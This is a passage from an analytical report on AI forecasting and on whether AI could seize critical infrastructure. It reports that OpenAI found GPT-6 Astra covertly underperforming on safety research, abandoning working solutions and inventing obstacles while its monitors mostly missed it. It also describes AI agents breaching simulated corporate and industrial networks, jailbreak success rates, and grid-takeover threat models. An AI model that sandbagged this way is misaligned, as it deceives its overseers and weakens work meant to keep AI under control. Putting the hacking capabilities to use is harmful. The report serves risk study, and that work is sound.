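METR found no major obstacle at Anthropic over the next year, including from limits on computing power for experiments, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more data. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is unfortunate because that analysis bears on the main point in dispute.

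In practice, the stock of chips can grow as AI improves, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. Revenue provides a second feedback loop, but a slower one, because companies can't build a chip factory in six months even with more money.

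### Retraining takes months

Each new AI researcher must be trained before it can work. Eth and Davidson treat this as a separate bottleneck, because training a leading model from scratch takes months. If each generation took three months to train, there could be at most four generations a year, no matter how quickly the AI came up with ideas.

Companies can reduce the delay caused by long training runs. If software efficiency doubles, a company can train a model as good as the last one in half the time. It can also improve an existing model through further training, better tools or more computing time per answer. A company that cares about speed might accept smaller models that finish training sooner.

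METR's findings suggest that the time needed to retrain models doesn't limit progress very tightly at present. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, or about one every month or two. The training runs may have overlapped, and METR didn't say how much of each model was new. Retraining time could still prevent AI from going from human level to far beyond it in days, but it probably wouldn't prevent a very large change between 2027 and the end of 2029.

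### Whether AI can judge its own research

Patel used to emphasise the obstacles, but in a November 2026 essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His comparison between AI research and mathematics assumes that a reliable test can pick out the successes from an enormous number of attempts.

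Critics objected that finding such a test is the hard part. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a comment by Cindy Wu, who says most of the work of building general AI lies in turning fuzzy ideas into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. For example, a company that wants an assistant with good judgement needs a numerical score to train it. If the score rewards answers that merely sound wise, the model will learn to sound wise without necessarily having good judgement.

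Patel replies that AI research already has good measures. A model in early training learns to predict text, and researchers can check how well it predicts text it has never seen. They could also test how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one measurable task often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works for images.

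The argument is strongest for the early stage of training, where predicting text is the goal. Elsewhere Patel gives a good counterexample when he says GPT-6 can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. The measures have improved enormously since GPT-3, and this has made models better at nearly everything, but very unevenly. An AI that improved its successors by the same measures might get much better at AI research while remaining mediocre at running a company or persuading a government.

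Patel accepts this unevenness but thinks it is temporary. He expects that AI with a narrow skill at research could make as much progress in a single year as the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and that one result would be systems that learn as flexibly as people do. It is still a guess that narrow systems can discover how to make a broad one, since neither they nor people have done so yet.

Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, raises a similar problem. Models showed little of it when METR had them design evaluations, and METR also found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' code changes that had passed automatic tests. When experiments need little compute, researchers can partly make up for poor taste by testing a hundred ideas instead of guessing the best one. But testing an idea in a large training run takes a lot of compute,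 so poor taste would use up chips that are already scarce.

Data may be another limit, because AI can't easily write its own practice problems in subjects where nobody can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that AI will probably need new methods before it can learn as much as people do from a few examples.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested part of this objection. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data had contributed more to progress in early training. But the main improvements in data were better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without knowing the subjects the text covers. This suggests that AI that is good at machine learning could do this work too. The study covers only public data for early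 training, so it leaves out the expert-written tasks that companies use later, where knowledge of the subject matters more.

### Researchers that hold back

AI systems that do research could also slow it by not doing their best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks and varied only the stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown almost no gap.

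The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. But the model didn't refuse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found out why.

This gives little reason to hope that misalignment will slow an intelligence explosion. The model used its full abilities on capabilities research but held back on safety research, so a company that relied on it for both would fall behind on the work meant to keep AI under control. If a future model held back on capabilities research too, progress would slow, but the company might blame a lack of good ideas. It would also be relying on a model that it couldn't trust or easily do without.

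### What would settle it in 2027

The clearest evidence for a feedback loop would be a second large acceleration on top of the first. METR's estimate of 1.9x has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a reading of 2.3x in late 2027 would be hard to distinguish from no change. A reading of 4x, with training compute still growing at its usual rate, would be hard to explain without AI speeding up the research. The evidence would be more convincing if OpenAI or Google showed the same pattern, and if progress also accelerated on work that is hard to check.

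A steady pace of progress would be evidence against the feedback loop if AI was doing much more of the research, but it would show little if AI's share of the work had barely risen. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a list of criticisms of the company that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If that share rose above half and the pace of progress stayed near twice the old rate, chips, data or the remaining human work would probably be holding progress back.

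Respondents to METR's survey predicted that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Comparing that prediction with their teams' actual output by then would help show how far to trust self-reports. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish an analysis of how fast it is progressing, which could replace some of the evidence it redacted.

A disappointing 2027 wouldn't convince everyone that the feedback loop is weak. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The companies might also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the companies did slow down, flat results in 2027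 would be evidence of their restraint and would leave the strength of the feedback loop unknown.

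## What forecasters predict and how well they have done

Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive in three main ways: building explicit models, surveying researchers, and collecting predictions on platforms and from standing panels. The models currently give much earlier dates than the surveys and panels. Differences in question wording explain some of the gap, but forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

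### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, is the most detailed public model of AI progress. It simulates a leading AI company whose progress depends on effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in software. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the company's coding and gets better at choosing experiments, which makes effective compute grow faster.

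The model gives dates for three main milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, which is AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The third is superintelligence.

The hardest step is deciding how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. At first the forecast relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. The result also depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. When one reader set every doubling in the December 2025 version to be equally hard, it predicted no Automated Coder until 2042.

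In an update on 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set this level. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder, and the model calculates when revenue would reach that amount. They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. They give uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

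The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. But the forecasts are not independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and each method feeds into the same simulation. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though they disclose that Eli Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own inputs.

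### From uplift to a date

Anyone can reproduce the simple uplift model. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and D is a doubling time in months, then

months remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so subtracting one gives AI's contribution. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for current uplift, 20x for an Automated Coder, and five months for AI's contribution to double. By these estimates, the contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

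| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Doublings | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo's medians) | 20x | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | May 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 10 months | 4.25 | March 2030 |

The second row is based on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported multiplier rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, the part above 1x, therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. This doubling time was lengthened to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. The third row uses the top of the 1.04x to 1.2x range from METR's repeated trial, which METR believes is too low.

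The required uplift matters least, since raising it from 20x to 32x delays the Automated Coder by only four months. Doubling the doubling time has a larger effect, a delay of 21 months. But the doubling time is hard to estimate, because it depends on how people's reports of their own speed change, and even a single report is unreliable.

A deeper problem is that uplift measures how fast people work with AI, while an Automated Coder has to work without people. If people had to do 1% of the coding themselves, uplift could pass 20x and approach 100x, and the company would still need its engineers. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task, because its authors find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some tasks forever. They are probably right in the long run, but people could easily still be better than AI at a few important coding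 tasks in 2028.

The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends mainly on how quickly AI improves at research taste. Lifland set this parameter at 2.1 and Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 in an AI Futures Project explanation of why they disagree. With Kokotajlo's settings, superintelligence arrives one year after the Automated Coder, and changing only this parameter to Lifland's value extends the gap to 1.75 years. If the Automated Coder arrived in May 2028, superintelligence would follow in May 2029 with Kokotajlo's value and in early 2030 with Lifland's. Lifland has since raised his value to 2.3.

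The forecasters adjust the model's dates using their own judgement. In August, Kokotajlo moved the date for the Automated Coder one month earlier, while Lifland moved it later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Their co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo's median date for top-expert-dominating AI was no later than about the start of 2029.

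### The November revision

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, and that without AI it would have reached only 1.2 times the old pace. These estimates imply that AI was multiplying progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The August model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

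All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They checked these dates with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does gives late 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. They also ran the August model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was multiplying progress by 1.7 in November 2026. In half of those runs, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027.

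This last result deserves little weight. A surprise at the 4% level is a reason to suspect that the model is wrong, and discarding the other runs doesn't fix a wrong model. Filtering works well if the model is sound and the world turned out to be one of its less likely cases. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the surprise and reached no strong conclusion. The simple extrapolations are more persuasive because they don't depend on the whole simulation, though several use Anthropic's data and none is independent of the others.

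The revision also relies heavily on METR's largely redacted evidence. At the low end of METR's range, with AI's share of the increase unchanged, the multiplier would be only about 1.2, the value tried for May. Mowshowitz thinks some forecasters are now overreacting but should have moved their dates months earlier.

These dates are all conditional forecasts, not predictions of what will actually happen. Since August, the authors have forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the authors want one. If someone gives a milestone a 60% chance under that assumption, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent it, the probability that it actually happens is 45%.

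### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had recently published at leading conferences or in leading journals. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to jdinkla, an online compilation of AI forecasts, the combined answer of 1,714 researchers was a 50% chance by 2047. The survey is old by the standards of this field, and knowing how to do AI research doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress.

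The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that forecasts repeatedly, so its members' views can be followed over time. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 they answered questions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

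- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

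The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Taken together, the median expert's answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057. The panel's definition requires less skill than top-expert-dominating AI, since it compares AI with very good professionals rather than the best. It also requires a commercial product, a reasonable price and agreement among panellists. Those requirements might add a few years, but they can't explain a difference of more than two decades, so the panel and AI Futures disagree about more than definitions.

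The panel is coming to expect faster progress. The institute also asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Forecasts from prediction platforms fall between the panel's and the model's. In February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to jdinkla. In May, a forecast combining Metaculus with two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi, had a median of 2031 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. All of these forecasts came before METR's November report, so they don't show how forecasters reacted to it.

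A forecast can have a median of 2031 even if 2027 is the most likely single year. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found this pattern on both Metaculus and Manifold in April 2025. The median is later because a war over Taiwan, for example, could delay AI by many years, while no event could bring it forward by as much from a date that is already close.

### How wording changes the answer

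AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, notes that this wording produced a median some seventy years later than a question about tasks did. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, and the wording shouldn't matter. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture a nurse or an electrician, and "task" something on a screen. The seventy-year gap is much larger than the three years that matter here.

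Forecasts on Metaculus also depend on how the milestone is defined. In December 2025 its users expected "weakly general" AI in October 2027, while in February 2026 their median for general AI was 2033. The harder question requires a system that can also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Two people who cite "the Metaculus date for AGI" without naming the question could mean dates about six years apart.

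The Forecasting Research Institute once misdescribed its own results by reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. A forecaster could answer 23% and still be certain that those panel members would be wrong. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected.

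Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, forecasts what AI will be able to do separately from how much people will use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years after that for AI to actually do half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten.

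| Forecast | What has to happen | Chance or median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if nobody slows down | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | General AI, including a physical assembly task | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
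| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AGI exists | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

### How past forecasts have done

Most experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 of them made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease in a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are now known. On the questions about three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given it 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

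The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected companies to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. A takeover of infrastructure would depend on both software and physical plant. The forecasters' errors are roughly what one would expect if software improves faster than people predict and physical plant more slowly, though a few questions can't establish a rule.

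Across all subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than the formula. This is a good reason to take METR's chart seriously, at least over a few years and for quantities that already have a trend, which the number of power grids under AI control does not.

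The institute's current panel seems to have made the same mistake. When the panel answered in spring 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even at the slowest pace METR has measured, the horizon would have reached eight hours in the summer of 2027. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which Naam puts nearer four hours. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has stayed about the same, the latest models' 80% horizon is already eight to ten hours. METR's newer tasks are different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the experts' date looks several years too late.

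Forecasters can also overcorrect. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The November figure was about 40 hours, which would grow to about 52 by the end of December at METR's latest growth rate. The January median was too low, but the outcome is likely to be slightly above the 40-hour mark in the January forecast, so the February guess now looks too high.

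### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* regularly grades its own scenario. In the August grade, reality was moving at an estimated 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had an Automated Coder arriving about 21 months after publication, so at 75% speed it would take 28 months and arrive in the summer of 2027. The April grade used a pace of 65%, which put the arrival at about the start of 2028. Some older predictions had been dropped from the evaluation by August, so not all of the change since April reflects faster progress. In the November estimate, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

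The forecasters grade their own predictions. They publish their estimates, but they also choose which measures to include and how to average them. Naam concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can do, but he also says that these forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

The scenario did better on technology than on politics. Its authors praise its section on early 2026, which predicted that AI would automate much of coding, and its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind. But they found no sign that China had merged its AI companies into one national project, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026. Security at the leading companies is also weaker than predicted, and a survey found no sign of the predicted rise in public concern about AI. These misses matter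 because, in the scenario, the decision to hand factories over to AI depends on the rivalry with China.

The authors' dates have moved in both directions:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, median somewhat later | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
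| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

The milestones differ. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do the whole research job, so the last change is even larger than it looks.

Many people misunderstood the date in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later. When they moved their forecasts later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. By April 2026 their forecasts were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed this mainly to faster growth in time horizons and the impressiveness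 of Opus 4.6, which led Kokotajlo to lower the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing every revision and for moving their dates both earlier and later. But in less than a year, Kokotajlo's forecast shifted by more than a year, and it did so twice if the November change is included. The November dates could easily move again, and a delay of two years would put superintelligence beyond the deadline.

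### Titotal's critique

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published the most thorough criticism of the original *AI 2027* model, focusing on its forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. *AI 2027* had given roughly 40% probability to time horizons growing exponentially and about the same to faster growth. Titotal argued that the faster curve had little theoretical or empirical support, and that many other curves fitted the same data but gave very different dates.

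The faster curve made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite in 50 months, whatever its starting value. The curve therefore guarantees a superhuman coder within about four years, even if AI doesn't speed up research. Titotal also objected that every run of the model started with a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had wide error bars, and that the published description didn't always match the code.

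Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He agreed with some of it and promised to change the description of the model, but still disagreed about the method. One defence of the faster curve is that an AI able to do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, so growth has to speed up at some point. Cotra has since given a more concrete reason to expect faster growth. A year-long software project usually consists of many shorter tasks, so AI agents that can reliably do two-week tasks might divide up the project and finish it.

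Some of the later revisions support titotal. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Titotal had criticised the original model's handling of this speedup. METR's time horizons have also continued to grow roughly exponentially, at a somewhat faster rate, with no sign of heading to infinity. But titotal questioned whether the original model justified its dates and didn't show that the dates were wrong. If METR's November estimate is right, research has sped up sooner than the December 2025 model predicted, and the original model's date may turn out to be nearly right for reasons the model didn't establish.

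### Hardly anyone forecasts control of infrastructure

None of these models, panels or platforms gives a probability that AI will control critical infrastructure by a particular date. Nearly all of their forecasts cover only capability milestones, so they are evidence about arrival, the first of the four links. Christiano and a few others give odds of takeover, but those are personal judgements.

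The panel came closest to this report's question in May and June 2026, when it forecast disasters caused by AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then about 15%. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

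A faulty AI program that blacked out a region would count as such an event, even if engineers restored power the next day and nobody lost control of the grid. This would be disruption, the easiest of the three grades. An AI system that seized the grid and ran it smoothly would not count.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put this at 1% by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly and 0.08% if it progresses slowly. The chance of takeover could be higher, because AI systems could take control without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the panel's August forecasts about the benefits of AI.

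When AI Impacts asked researchers about losing control of AI, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, including permanent and severe disempowerment. But none of the questions had a deadline near 2029 or mentioned infrastructure.

A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't show whom to trust on this one. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027, and there is no record of similar predictions to check that judgement against.

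Forecasters could ask more useful questions. For example, they could ask whether, before 2030, an AI system acting against a utility's wishes will control the switching of a regional power grid for at least 24 hours, or whether it will keep the grid running for a month while people try to regain control. They could also ask how those chances would change if AI passed particular tests. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in a pilot where eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI would speed up research and affect society under several hypothetical scenarios. For infrastructure, the obvious first tests are ones where AI agents try to break into industrial networks.

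## Whether AI could break into infrastructure

AI agents have already broken into simulated company networks and taken control of industrial equipment in laboratories. People are also using them to attack real organisations, including energy companies. The second of the four links is whether a superintelligence could seize a power grid, which depends partly on its hacking skill and partly on how engineers built the grid.

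### Between the office and the pumps

A utility's operational technology is usually older and more varied than its office network. Operators monitor and control the plant through software called SCADA, which sends commands to small computers called programmable logic controllers. This equipment often stays in service for decades, so one utility may own controllers of several makes and ages, and an attack that works on one may fail on another.

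Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* says that thirty years ago, anyone who wanted to change how a waterworks dosed its chemicals had to walk into the building. Now operators log in from home and suppliers from other states. Well-run utilities still keep barriers between the office and the plant, but many small ones don't. In May 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic security requirements. In November 2023, intruders took over an internet-exposed controller at a pumping station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand.

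Industrial plants have protections that office networks lack. Staff can often turn a valve or close a breaker by hand, and separate safety systems shut equipment down when pressure, temperature or speed passes a limit. Some of these systems are mechanical, but others run software, which attackers have targeted. A Russian state institute developed malware called Triton for this purpose, and an attack that used it shut down a Saudi refinery, according to the research organisation MITRE. The shutdown would achieve a saboteur's aim, but not that of an AI system trying to keep the refinery running under its control.

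### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power supplied by three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, leaving about 225,000 customers without electricity for one to six hours. It was the first blackout that investigators confirmed was caused by a cyberattack. The United States and Britain blame Russian military intelligence. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, who analysed the attack in 2016 for the SANS Institute and the North American power industry, concluded that the hackers had been in the companies' networks for at least six months, collecting passwords and learning how each company's control system worked.

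At one company, an operator watched the cursor move across the screen and open breakers, and could not take back control. The hackers had seized important equipment, but they held it only very briefly, until crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The hackers also wrecked some of the remote-control equipment, so the companies had to run parts of the grid manually for months.

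AI could shorten the six months of preparation and repeat it at many companies at once, without a team of specialists for each. It would not slow the crews' recovery work, but Ukraine's companies had staff who were used to working by hand. A utility with more automation and fewer field workers would take longer to recover.

### The UK's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI hacking skill with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an AI agent attacks on its own. One range, *The Last Ones*, simulates a corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the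 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished it once in 10 attempts, TechInformed reported. Kimi K3's developer then released the model for anyone to run, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, *Zero Energy*, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. *Zero Energy* simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate office, management and research systems. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave them no hint of how to do it and, unlike in its earlier ranges, planted no route to the goal.

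| Model | Range | Reported (2026) | Successful runs | Median cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial) | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | July | 1 of 10 | – |
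| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 12 of 12 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would have been less than 5%. The models also did original security research during their runs, something AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

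Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching to notice the intruder and cut it off during those 15 hours. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no login credentials.

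In other ways, Zero Energy was harder to attack than a real network, because it lacked the careless users and forgotten old servers that most companies have. AISI also thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

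### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has its own scale for dangerous hacking ability, and "Critical" is the top level. According to OpenAI, a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and builds working attacks on them without human help.
- It devises and carries out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

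In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. In the system card of 3 September, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it, Forkast reported. AISI says its December result supports the rating for both Astra models.

Astra's "Critical" rating doesn't mean that it can break into everything. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real systems, where the model failed more than 60% of the challenges. It solved 86 of 226, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rating also doesn't require a model to control a physical process, such as operating a pump.

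Public versions of these models have safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring and account bans make repeated attempts harder. These safeguards mainly protect against people who misuse the model, and would do much less against a model that pursued its own goals.

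### Tests on industrial equipment

AISI's *Cooling Tower* range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. That score is now seven months old, and models have since improved a great deal on office networks.

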